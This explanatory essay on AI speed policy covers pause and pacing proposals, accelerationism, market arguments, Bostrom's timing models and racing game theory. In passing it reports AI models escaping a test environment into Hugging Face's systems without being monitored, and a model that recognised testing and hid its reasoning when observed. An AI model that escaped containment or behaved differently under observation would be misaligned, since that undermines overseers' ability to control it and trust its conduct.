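# Should AI progress be sped up, slowed down or left to the market, or should institutions adapt to it?

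## What does it mean to speed up, slow down or leave alone the progress of AI?

People disagree about how fast artificial intelligence (AI) should advance and who, if anyone, should decide. Most take one of four positions. Some want governments to speed AI up, some want governments to slow it down, and others would let competition between companies set the pace. A fourth group thinks it more useful to adapt institutions to AI. Institutions are established ways of organising work, knowledge or government, such as courts, professions and drug regulators.

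People in this debate often misunderstand one another because "AI progress" can mean that AI models are getting better, that companies are offering more of them for sale, or that more people are using them. A policy that slows one of these may not affect the others.

### Three speeds

A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train the strongest AI models by feeding a very large computer program huge amounts of data and adjusting it until it performs well. A model's capabilities are the things it can do, whether or not anyone uses it for them. Frontier models are the most capable models at a given time. GPT-4 was a frontier model when OpenAI released it in March 2023, but it is far from one now.

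Frontier capabilities, product releases and diffusion each move at a different speed. Companies release products such as chatbots, coding tools and services for other firms, while diffusion is the spread of a technology into everyday use by people, firms and governments. In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) make nearly the same distinctions, calling the development of new methods "invention" and the building of products "innovation". In slides for a talk on *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan gives an example of each stage: a large language model (the kind of AI that reads and writes text), a code editor that runs on it, and people who use AI to make simple apps for themselves.

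The gaps between the stages can be wide. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a study in which 40% of US adults used generative AI in August 2024, but so rarely that it took up only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. There can also be a gap between developing a capability and releasing it. In April 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its unreleased model Claude Mythos could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

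If a government ordered every company tomorrow to stop training stronger models, people could still use ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini as they do today, businesses could keep finding uses for them, and researchers could keep studying them, according to a 2026 podcast episode from the nonprofit 80,000 Hours. Frontier capabilities would more or less stop rising, but the technology would keep spreading, perhaps for many years. Companies would also keep releasing models for a while, until they ran short of new ones to sell. Campaigners for a halt have said from the start that this is what they mean. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, explained in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that its proposal did not affect systems already on the market.

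A government can also slow releases without slowing the development of new capabilities. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that in the early summer of 2026 Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks to comply with US export controls, and US officials made OpenAI delay the full rollout of GPT-5.6. Those measures limited who could use finished models but did not require either company to stop training the next one. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Elon Musk drew the same distinction that September, saying that research was unlikely to slow but companies could keep new capabilities from the public.

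How much slower releases help depends on whether the danger arises before or after a model is released. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a closed test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Slower releases would not have prevented this, because one of the two was, according to Nolan, a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release.

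Diffusion can also slow without a slowdown in AI development. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, mention bans on legal advice from AI and resistance to self-driving cars. Such rules and attitudes considerably reduce the number of people who benefit from AI models without changing the models themselves.

The three speeds affect one another over time. A better product attracts customers and investors, whose money pays for the next round of training, so a long freeze on releases would probably slow progress at the frontier eventually.

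### Ideas behind the argument

The standard economic reason to doubt that companies will choose the right pace on their own is that their actions have externalities, which are costs or benefits that fall on people who had no part in the decision. Hugging Face, for example, bore a cost from a test that OpenAI designed and ran. When a company publishes a way of making models safer, its rivals can use the method without paying for it. Companies have reason to go too fast when they escape part of the harm they cause, and too slowly when they can't collect the full value of what they create, so the existence of externalities doesn't settle whether a government should speed up or slow down AI.

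Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. It is a problem because developers shape a model's behaviour through training rather than writing it line by line. The resulting behaviour can differ from those intentions in ways that show up only once the model is more capable or has more freedom to act.

Recursive self-improvement is AI helping to build more capable AI, which then does the same. It is called full when no human takes part. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's code. Full recursive self-improvement had not happened by then, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*, though Anthropic warned that it might come before most institutions were ready. If each generation of models shortens the wait for the next, progress will speed up even if everyone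 leaves it alone. Recursive self-improvement also makes alignment more pressing, since a model with the wrong aims would be designing its successors.

### Four things to ask of a government

A government can speed up AI progress by subsidising chips, data centres and research, or by removing obstacles such as slow permits for power plants. The venture capitalist Andreessen (2023), in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, defines accelerationism as "the conscious and deliberate propulsion of technological development", and wants much more nuclear power to support it.

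Leaving AI to the market means that the government offers no subsidies to speed it up and sets no caps to slow it down, though ordinary laws on matters such as fraud and theft still apply. Competition among companies for customers, investors and staff then determines the pace. 80,000 Hours describes the present arrangement in roughly these terms, as letting the companies race and trusting them to slow down if things get dangerous. This description is only partly accurate for 2026, because a government that delays the release of particular models is no longer leaving AI to the market.

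Speeding up AI is different from leaving its pace to the market, though the two are easily confused because supporters of both dislike limits on AI. Andreessen confuses them within one text, arguing that central planning always fails and then calling for deliberate acceleration. A subsidy assumes that the market's pace is too slow, and someone who trusts the market to set the pace has as much reason to reject that assumption as to reject a cap. The two positions coincide only where the obstacle to AI is a government rule.

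Some forms of deceleration are stricter than others. Pacing means deliberately limiting how fast frontier capabilities rise, without halting development. Anthropic's chief executive calls for this in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He wants companies to take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and outside evaluators to confirm that they have done so. A pause is a halt to training more capable models, either for a set time or until some condition is met. The campaign group PauseAI, in its *Theory of Change*, seeks a worldwide halt to frontier development until people know how to do it safely and under democratic control.

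A ban is nominally the most restrictive proposal. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses human ability, and more than 134,000 people have signed it. The signers would lift the prohibition once scientists broadly agreed that the work was safe and the public strongly supported it. Because the ban could be lifted, it differs from PauseAI's conditional pause mainly in what it covers.

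Institutional adaptation means that a government changes institutions so that society gains from AI and withstands its harms. In medicine, for example, AI may well find promising drugs faster, but clinical trials take years, so Kapoor and colleagues want researchers and regulators to ask how to test drugs more quickly. They also want society to be more resilient, meaning better able to prevent, absorb and recover from harm done with or by AI. In July 2026, more than 200 economists, AI researchers, executives and Nobel laureates made a similar demand. They urged governments and businesses to prepare at once for a change that could be larger and much faster than the Industrial Revolution, according to CMS's *‘We Must Act Now’* (2026). Governments and businesses can prepare for fast change without taking a view on whether to slow it.

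Adaptation is therefore compatible with nearly any policy on the pace of AI. The Future of Life Institute's letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) asked for a pause, but also for new regulators and well-funded institutions to cope with economic and political disruption. Kapoor and colleagues, who favor adaptation, grant that slowing down can provide valuable time, but object to making the status quo the goal. A government could also slow the frontier while speeding up diffusion, by capping the training of new models and helping hospitals and schools use existing ones.

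The real conflicts arise when two policies act on the same speed. A government cannot sensibly subsidise larger training runs and cap them at once, and leaving frontier development to the market rules out doing either. Adaptation also conflicts with the stronger forms of deceleration. Narayanan and Kapoor argued in 2025 that drastic measures designed for uncontrollable superintelligence would make matters much worse if AI turned out to be like other technologies. Someone who accepts this argument can still favour slowing AI to gain time, but not through such drastic measures.

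### From the 2023 letter to the essays of November 2026

In its letter of 22 March 2023, the Future of Life Institute called on all AI companies to begin a public and verifiable pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. It asked governments to impose a moratorium if the companies would not pause. More than 31,000 people signed. The companies did not pause, and a year later the Future of Life Institute (2024) concluded that developers were committed mainly to speed and their own competitive advantage.

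Andreessen's manifesto of 16 October 2023 became the accelerationist answer to such proposals. He wrote that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives", because AI could prevent deaths from disease, accidents and war. Both sides assumed that the issue to argue about was how fast frontier AI should advance. Narayanan and Kapoor disputed this in April 2025. They argued that benefits and risks come mainly from putting AI to use, that this takes decades, and that the speed at which methods improve therefore has little direct influence on AI's effects.

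Calls to slow frontier AI development returned in 2026, this time from inside the companies. On 4 June Anthropic argued that the world should have the option of slowing or temporarily halting frontier development, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in on 21 July. A week later employees of several competing AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that now has 1,386 signatures. The signers include Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind.

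The statement's only request is that the US government support international work on the "technical and governance tools" anyone would need to pace automated AI development deliberately. It leaves open whether and when to use them, though many people took it for a call to slow down. The signers warn that AI companies may be close to automating AI research, that capabilities could then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control them, and that competition keeps any one company or country from slowing down alone. They add that the world currently has no way to slow the whole frontier deliberately.

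The wording is vague about what the tools would be. Nolan reports that the companies want neutral, government-backed arrangements to verify a slowdown and hold everyone to the same rules. The vague wording also accommodates signers who disagree with one another. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that they did not want a pause. Leo Gao of OpenAI, in a personal comment beside the statement, wrote that survival depends on coordinating to slow the race. Ilya Sutskever, who runs the company Safe Superintelligence, backed the effort but cautioned that a bad implementation could make things worse.

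In September 2026, Amodei moved from discussing the option of a slowdown to arguing that companies should slow the improvement of their models now so that safety work could keep up. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed in public. That month OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security, as it later disclosed in *People must remain in control of the future*. On 10 November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan restated the case for adaptation, with more emphasis than before on how transformative AI could be and how quickly its capabilities were likely to improve.

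On 30 November the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both published proposals. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejected stopping or pausing AI as infeasible and undesirable, and outlined a law that would include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies keep competing but agree on limits to how far AI may surpass people, and raise those limits as safety methods improve. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*, the proposals differ mainly in who decides. Amodei would let public agencies or licensed outsiders block a model's training or release, while Altman and Brockman rely on standards that the companies share and give governments no specific part in enforcing them.

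## Why do some want AI to advance faster?

The proposals that Anthropic and OpenAI made in November 2026 are based on a worry that AI is advancing too fast, or soon will be. Others think slowing it down would be the greater mistake.

Some people want faster AI because they believe technology in general should advance quickly. Effective accelerationism, a movement popular in Silicon Valley, promotes fast and unconstrained development, especially of AI, as the way to solve the world's problems. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), who criticise the movement in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, say its main claims include that everything good comes from growth, that free markets organise a technological society best, and that intelligence and energy use should increase each other without limit. Several of these claims appear in Andreessen's 2023 manifesto. Someone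 who believes them would want faster AI even without competition from China.

Most officials and executives who favour speed have narrower reasons. In *Trump is betting his presidency on AI. Can he sell it?*, Smith (2025) reports that one official attributed President Donald Trump's enthusiasm to the amounts of money involved. A big car company might promise to invest $5 billion or $10 billion, but the day after his second inauguration, Trump appeared with Altman to announce an investment of $500 billion. Many in the administration also credited AI with nearly all of the country's economic growth.

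Companies have money at stake too. AI-related shares fell worldwide on the Monday after Amodei called for a slowdown in September 2026, according to Financial Express' *‘Fear plays into China’s hands’* (2026). Two weeks later, Ravi Kumar S argued against a slowdown in Time magazine, in *The Case Against Pacing the AI Frontier* (Kumar, 2026). He is chief executive of Cognizant, which earns money by helping other companies adopt AI and so benefits from a steady supply of better models. That doesn't make him wrong, and the companies that want pacing have interests too. Vice President JD Vance told reporters it felt a "bit weird" that so many of those companies were begging the government to regulate them.

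### The cost of delay

Andreessen claims that slowing AI causes deaths, on the grounds that people are dying of diseases that more capable AI would help to cure and that slower progress would delay the cures. To conclude that slowing down is wrong, he must also assume that the delay wouldn't save even more lives by making AI safer.

About 170,000 people die every day, according to the philosopher Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). That is 62 million a year. If AI will eventually prevent some share of these deaths, and slowing the frontier by a year postpones this by a year, then the delay leads to one year's worth of deaths that AI would have prevented. A catastrophe that killed everyone would take about 8.3 billion lives. Dividing the deaths caused by the delay by 8.3 billion gives the fall in the probability of such a catastrophe that would make up for the delay.

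| Share of deaths that AI would prevent | Lives lost to a one-year delay | Fall in extinction risk that would make up for it |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 620,000 | 0.0075 percentage points |
| 10% | 6.2 million | 0.075 percentage points |
| 50% | 31 million | 0.37 percentage points |
| 100% | 62 million | 0.75 percentage points |

If AI would prevent a tenth of all deaths, a year's delay that lowers the risk from, say, 5% to 4.9% would save more lives in expectation than it loses. If the delay instead raised the risk by the same amount, another 8.3 million people would die in expectation. Whether a delay is worthwhile therefore depends on how it changes the risk, which nobody can estimate to a tenth of a percentage point.

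The assumption that cures would come a full year later is probably too generous to Andreessen. Bostrom himself doubts that AI just short of human level would reduce deaths quickly, because new treatments must pass long clinical trials and then reach people around the world. If trials are what limits the pace, delaying frontier AI by a year may delay cures by much less than a year. Counting deaths also gives a death at 85 the same weight as a death at five. If AI gave each person it saved ten more years, while a catastrophe took an average of 40 years from each person, the falls in risk in the table would be a quarter as large.

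The table leaves out people who don't exist yet. Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, counted everyone who might ever live. By his most cautious estimate, a civilisation spread across our supercluster of galaxies could support so many people that each second of delay in getting there forgoes more than ten trillion lives. This looks like an overwhelming reason to hurry, but he drew the opposite lesson. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades wastes a minute fraction of what is possible, while extinction wastes all of it. Since 1% of a billion years is ten million years, he concluded that lowering existential risk by a single percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. (Existential risk covers extinction and any other permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential.)

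In his 2026 paper, Bostrom asked which timing would be best for people alive today, and came out much more in favour of speed. This wasn't a change of sides, because he had already written in 2003 that people who care only about actual people, rather than possible ones, must weigh the risk of dying of old age against the risk of dying in a catastrophe.

His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average, and that a successful superintelligence would keep everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, for a life expectancy of 1,400 years. If the launch has a probability x of killing everyone, it raises average life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, which holds for any x below 97%. This threshold is high mainly because of the assumed 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to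 people's lives, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%, according to a table in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*.

Bostrom then allows for waiting while safety research lowers the risk. Waiting is worthwhile for roughly as long as a year's research cuts the risk of catastrophe by more than the risk of dying of something else that year. In symbols, the best wait is

t = (1/r) × ln[p(m + r) / (m − n)]

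where p is the risk of catastrophe at the start, r is the rate at which research lowers it, and m and n are the yearly risks of death before and after a successful launch. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, the best wait is about eight months. For a starting risk of 50% it is more than nine years, and for 5% he would launch at once.

These waits are short partly because Bostrom simplifies the death rate. To give people 40 more years on average, he sets the yearly risk of death at a constant 2.5%. But only about 0.75% of the world's population, or 62 million people, die each year, so the model makes the first years of waiting more than three times as deadly as they would be. With the actual death rate in the formula, the best wait for a starting risk of 20% rises from eight months to about eleven years, or somewhat less after allowing for the ageing of people alive today.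 So even someone who cares only about existing people could favour a long delay at a moderate level of risk.

Bostrom also says that if safety research speeds up once researchers can study the finished system, he would hurry towards human-level AI and then pause for some months or a few years before deploying it fully. This requires a developer far enough ahead to pause at that moment, and he notes that today's leader is only a few months ahead.

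People who are old, sick or poor have the most to gain and the least to lose from an early launch of superintelligence, so Bostrom would favour launching it even sooner if their interests counted for more. But he grants that it would make sense to wait much longer if today's kind of AI or ordinary medicine produced good anti-ageing treatments.

He does not offer any of this as policy. In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he wrote that he would not argue that counting only existing people is the correct view. One commenter there thought society obviously should never decide on that basis, and the reply was that voters and governments usually take an even narrower view, caring little about existing people in other countries.

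### Staying ahead of China

Some people oppose slowing AI down in the United States because of rivalry with China. They argue that China will keep developing AI whatever the United States does, and will overtake the United States if it slows down. They expect the country with the best AI to gain great economic and military power, and many Americans think it would be far worse for China to have that power than for the United States.

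US policy has followed this reasoning since July 2025. In the preface to the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), Trump called "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" a national security imperative. The government predicted on the plan's web page that whoever had the largest AI ecosystem would set global standards. The plan instructed federal agencies to identify and repeal rules that could hinder AI, including environmental ones, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump rolls out ‘Winning the AI Race’ action plan* (2025). Trump also signed orders the day the plan was released to speed up permits for data centres and promote exports of American AI.

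The plan covered more than speed. The summary in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan*, an entry in a database of AI policies, lists research on how models work internally, model evaluations and protection against biological threats. *Trump's Plan for AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that the plan's key items were still proposals, limited to what the federal government and its agencies can do.

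Trump returned to the rivalry when Amodei called for a slowdown in September 2026. "Whoever wins AI wins," he told reporters on 13 September, according to AP's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*. He conceded that "we can put guardrails", but accused unnamed "negative forces" of warning about things that wouldn't happen. The next day he wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, and that a "SICK conspiracy" against AI pleased only China, according to The Korea Times' *Trump dismisses need for guardrails as a 'SICK conspiracy' against AI* (2026). He also phoned Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, while Huang was on stage at a conference, and told him that fears of an AI takeover were a hoax.

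He was milder in November, after the Democrats had won the midterm elections. The Indian Express' *US President Donald Trump says AI risks can be managed* quotes him telling CBS that he didn't mind guardrails as long as they did not put the United States in "a deep second position" behind China. He was ready to work with Democrats on safeguards, according to Financial Express' *'China has no guardrails'*. (China does have some. It has regulated public chatbots since 2023.)

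Trump was equally worried about China in September and November, but he drew different conclusions. The rivalry gives the United States a reason not to fall behind, but the country could still slow down a little while it is ahead, or slow China down, for example by restricting its access to advanced chips. TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* reports that Amodei, in the same essay that called on companies to slow down, also wrote that a Chinese lead in AI would pose a grave danger to the world.

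Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) go further, arguing in *Against racing to AGI* that it isn't in a country's interest at all to race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as good as the best people at every mental task. They start by granting their opponents a great deal, including that AGI is feasible soon and that a country with sole control of it could dominate all the others.

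They describe the rivalry as a game between two countries. If neither races, each gets 3 points, and if both race, each gets 2. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets nothing. Whatever the other country does, each scores higher by racing, even though both would be better off if neither raced than if both did. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum first lower the score for a race between both countries from 2 to 1, because countries in a hurry take less care, so the AI might escape human control or someone might misuse it. A country that feared domination might start a war to prevent it, and AI that could locate hidden nuclear missiles and submarines would make a first strike more tempting. Solving alignment would address only the danger of AI escaping human control. Racing also makes much safety research less useful, since there's little point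 in testing whether a model is dangerous if nobody is willing to stop when it is.

Next they lower the score for racing alone from 4 to 3. A small lead may not be enough to dominate anyone, and a large one is hard to keep, because rivals can steal the leader's model, train their own on its answers or sabotage the leader's data centre. Rapid recursive self-improvement could create a large lead, but it would make it more likely that no country controlled the result.

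They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. This is true only in the strict sense, where a dominant strategy must always do better than the alternative. If its rival holds back, a country now gets 3 points whether it races or not. If its rival races, the country gets 1 point for racing and 0 for holding back. Racing therefore never does worse than holding back, and it does better when the rival races. The exact numbers are only illustrative, but the problem comes from how they rank.

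The case against racing therefore depends on whether one country's restraint makes the other less likely to race. With these scores, holding back is the better choice if it reduces the rival's chance of racing by more than a third. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think that racing would persuade a rival that it had to race too. A country that held back could still discourage the other from racing by threatening sabotage or by making agreements backed by inspections and sanctions. They also denied in 2025 that a race was under way, citing research that found no good evidence that China was pursuing one. Trump's remarks since then make it harder to believe that the United States is not racing.

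They take no position on what a country should do if its rival were certain to race. If the danger of extinction is high enough, joining the race could be worse than losing it, because a country can survive its rival's victory but not extinction. The argument from rivalry is therefore most persuasive to people who think China will race regardless and AI is unlikely to kill everyone.

### Safety through use

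Some people argue that faster progress would make AI safer, because developers find many of a system's faults only by building it and letting people use it. If so, a slowdown would also delay finding and fixing those faults.

One argument for advancing AI faster is that alignment research might need frontier models. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reject the conclusion but give two reasons why the research might need them. What researchers learn from weak models may not hold for stronger ones, and strong models can do some of the research. OpenAI once planned to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability and use it to align more powerful systems.

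The Hugging Face break-in partly supports the argument, because the whole industry learned from it. But OpenAI's agents ran for days without anyone monitoring them, and Hugging Face noticed the break-in before OpenAI did, according to a security executive TechRadar interviewed. People can learn from mistakes only if someone notices them and the damage is small enough to repair.

A faster pace also leaves less time for learning. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that if development is twice as fast, companies replace each model with a stronger one in half the time, so researchers have half as long to study it or get its help. The argument therefore supports using and testing existing models widely more than it supports training stronger ones sooner. Bostrom accepts that researchers learn most from the finished system, which is why he wants a pause once they have it.

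Opponents of a pause also warn that AI capabilities would jump when it ended. During the pause, chip makers would keep producing more and better chips, and researchers would keep finding better methods. AI companies could use this unused stock of chips and methods, called an overhang, all at once when training resumed. Bostrom thinks such a jump could be more dangerous than steady progress, partly because people would have had no chance to get used to the models in between.

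The overhang could be large. O'Neill and colleagues report that the computing power used to train frontier models doubled every five to six months between 2010 and 2024. If the supply of computing power grew as fast during a two-year pause, the first model trained afterwards could use at least 16 times as much as the last model before it. The increase would probably be smaller, because companies would buy fewer chips if they couldn't train new models on them.

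Even a large jump after a pause would at most bring capabilities up to where they would have been without it, so the world would still have gained some time. The danger would be the suddenness of the jump, which a government could reduce by raising the permitted size of training runs in steps. Pacing creates less of an overhang because companies keep training stronger models throughout.

Neither remedy would work indefinitely. As chips and methods improve, developers need less hardware for a given capability, and they could eventually train dangerous models without large data centres. Bostrom describes an extreme case in which a pause lasts until superintelligence can run on consumer hardware, at which point no government could control who built it. The longer a pause lasts, the more it would have to restrict chips and research as well as training.

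## What happens to the pace if the market sets it?

People can oppose a slowdown without wanting the government to speed AI up. In September 2026 Jensen Huang of Nvidia told a conference that companies should pause when a product isn't safe and otherwise "run as fast as they can", according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown*. He saw no need for new laws. If he is right, each company can choose its own speed, and its customers, its investors and the courts will correct it when it chooses badly. (Huang has a stake in the answer, since AI companies buy Nvidia's chips to train their models.)

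### Why companies might choose well

To set the best pace, a government would need to know what the next training run will cost, which faults engineers have already fixed and how much a hospital or a law firm would pay for a better model. Thousands of people each know a small part of this, and much of it would be out of date by the time an agency collected it. In a market nobody has to collect it, because a company loses money if it builds more than its customers will pay for, and then has to cut back. The economist Friedrich Hayek made this argument against central planning in the 1940s.

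Regulators know especially little when a technology is new. Bryan and Teodoridis (2024), in *Balancing market innovation incentives and regulation in AI*, note that the first draft of the European Union's AI Act, from 2021, ran to more than 100 pages but didn't contain the words "large language model" or "generative". ChatGPT came out the following year. They also describe how US regulators narrowed the choice of nuclear reactors. Researchers were working on dozens of types in the 1950s, but by 1962 the Atomic Energy Commission was accepting only applications for "proven reactor concepts". Light water reactors became dominant worldwide, although even then experts didn't consider them the most promising type for efficiency or safety.

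Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, wants the United States to stick to "permissionless innovation", RealClearPolicy's *Regulation and the Case for Permissionless Innovation* (2025) reports. Under this approach, people may build and sell new technology without first asking a government, and the law deals with harm when it occurs. In testimony to Congress, Thierer (2025) contrasted America's "try-first" approach with Europe's "regulate-first" one, which he said treats entrepreneurs as guilty until proven innocent. He added that paperwork favours big companies because small ones can't afford it. He credits America's lead in computing to decisions in the 1990s to leave digital technology largely unregulated.

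That history is less helpful for frontier AI than for most software. When an early website failed, it mostly hurt its owners and users, so trying things first and fixing them later carried little risk. Thierer himself would put federal standards bodies in charge of frontier models' safety and security, with more money and authority if needed, though he would also have Congress override state rules on these models.

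Customers may push AI companies to take some of the care that a regulator would otherwise require. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argued in September 2026 that people won't want AI agents that don't do what they ask, so any company that neglects alignment will fall behind. He also expected companies to avoid harm because they would be liable for it, according to Thomas (2026), in *Zuckerberg rejects calls for co-ordinated slowdown in AI development*. David Sacks, who chairs President Trump's council of science advisers, similarly wrote that after the Hugging Face break-in it was "simply good business" for OpenAI and Anthropic to give up some power for reliability, as quoted in The Tribune's *Frontier AI slowdown debate intensifies as David Sacks urges voluntary action*.

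Customers may also limit the pace by being slow to adopt new models. Chris Selland, who lectures on entrepreneurship, told PYMNTS for *Experts Say Potential Frontier AI Slowdown Won’t Slow Adoption* that it makes economic sense to push the frontier only as fast as the market can absorb it. Maya Mikhailov, who runs the AI company Savvi AI, said that most business customers don't use the newest models, which cost billions of dollars to train. But what most customers use may matter little, because the top 1% of businesses provide the vast majority of AI companies' revenue from business customers, and they may well want the newest models.

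AI companies also use their own models. According to 80,000 Hours, OpenAI reports that its agents do about three days of work for every day its human researchers work. A stronger model can therefore be worth building because it speeds up the company's own research, even if customers have barely begun to use the previous one. Selland's argument gets weaker as AI does more of the research.

Zuckerberg's argument works best for faults that customers notice and dislike. It works less well for misuse, because a fraudster also wants an agent that reliably does what it is told. And the Hugging Face break-in happened during a test, so no customer could have avoided it by choosing a different product. Weeks before Zuckerberg's post, Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to settle claims by US states that it had designed Facebook and Instagram to addict children. It didn't admit wrongdoing, but if the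 states were right, neither customers nor the threat of lawsuits had prevented the harm.

### Too fast and too slow at once

Externalities can lead a company to move too fast or too slowly. As an example of moving too fast, suppose a company would gain $10 billion by releasing a model this year rather than next. The early release would do an expected $15 billion of harm to outsiders, and the company expects courts to make it pay for $3 billion of that. It would still expect to come out $7 billion ahead by releasing early, even though the harm to outsiders exceeds the $10 billion gain.

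Now suppose the same company could spend $2 billion on research that would earn it $1 billion and be worth $4 billion to other companies, which could build on the results without paying. It won't do the research, although society would gain $3 billion. Bryan and Teodoridis think that markets usually invest too little in innovation for this reason, and that strict liability can make the problem worse, because a company must then pay for all the harm from its inventions but collects only part of the benefit.

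Companies don't seem to be underinvesting in frontier models. Anthropic has reportedly committed at least $518 billion to computing over the coming decade, about 80% of which it can't cancel, according to Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*. Part of the reward for being first is business that would otherwise have gone to a rival, which benefits the winner but adds little for society. Companies can therefore spend too much on speed even when outsiders suffer no harm. They are more likely to underinvest in work that is easy to copy and hard to sell, such as better safety tests for models. The market could therefore move too fast on capabilities and too slowly on safety research.

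A single speed limit or subsidy for all AI would correct one of these errors and make the other worse. Charging companies for harm and paying for research that everyone can use would be better, but Bryan and Teodoridis warn that regulators would have to judge both while knowing less than the companies do.

### Progress in the wrong direction

Markets also influence what kind of AI companies build. Bryan and Teodoridis recount the economist Daron Acemoglu's argument that companies will put too much effort into replacing workers. A hospital deciding whether to replace a worker with an AI system, for example, counts the salary it would save but not what the worker would lose. Acemoglu also expects companies to give too little weight to harms such as misinformation, since these hardly affect profits.

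Bryan and Teodoridis add that companies may crowd into one fashionable approach and neglect others that could be better or safer. Universities can explore some of the neglected approaches, though scientists follow fashions too, because they need grants and publications. Slowing AI down wouldn't correct its direction, because a slower market would have the same biases.

Competition sometimes makes technology safer. Companies that compete to sell coding assistants need models that follow instructions, so they may make AI easier to control without thinking about safety. In 2024, Bryan and Teodoridis also cited growing evidence that more complex models might be easier to align and interpret, in which case limiting model size could delay solving those problems.

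Later experience has been less encouraging. 80,000 Hours reports that OpenAI's model Astra could tell about half the time that it was being tested, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told someone was reading it. Customers pay mainly for obedience in everyday use, and a model can be more obedient in that way while being harder to check.

### A race with two teams

Companies may cut precautions to win a race when being first is very profitable and they lose little by causing harm. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of this. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c* (its skill at building AI) and chooses a safety level *s* from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI succeeds with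 probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. The losers' precautions don't change these probabilities.

Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. If *e* is 1, a team thinks losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose team A has a capability of 1.2 and team B has 1.0, both teams know this, and enmity is 1. If A takes every precaution, it scores 0.2. B can beat that by lowering its safety level to 0.79, which gives it a score of 0.21 and a 79% chance of avoiding disaster. A then has to cut its own safety to stay ahead, and the two keep undercutting each other until A's safety has fallen to 0.2. At that point A scores 1.0, and B could match it only by taking no precautions, which would make disaster certain. B has nothing to gain from doing that, so A wins with an 80% chance of disaster.

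When teams know each other's capabilities, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. If enmity in the example were 0.5, A's safety would be 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4 and the risk would fall to 60%, because B would have less reason to try to prevent A's success. A lead of 1 or more would let A take every precaution even at full enmity.

Armstrong and colleagues then draw each team's capability at random from a range between 0 and µ. Since a team can gain at most 1 point by dropping all its precautions, a larger µ means that skill matters more than risk-taking. With µ = 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

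| Teams and enmity | Teams know nobody's capability | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

In this model, adding teams makes the race more dangerous, partly because the leader tends to have a smaller lead. The exception is when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal. With µ = 10 and full enmity, the risk is 1.3% with two teams but 0.5% with five, because only weak teams take big risks and the best of five teams is rarely weak.

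In the table, information about capabilities also makes the race more dangerous, because a leader that knows a rival is close behind has more reason to cut precautions. AI companies publish test scores with most new models, so they know much about one another's capabilities, though they keep some of their strongest models secret.

Several assumptions make the model's results pessimistic. The first team to finish takes everything, whereas in the real market several companies can sell good AI systems at once. The teams race only once, so they can't learn from a small accident. The model also leaves out customers, courts and regulators. At full enmity, a team considers losing as bad as a disaster, but a team that thought a disaster would kill everyone would surely rather lose, so its enmity (*e*) would be much lower.

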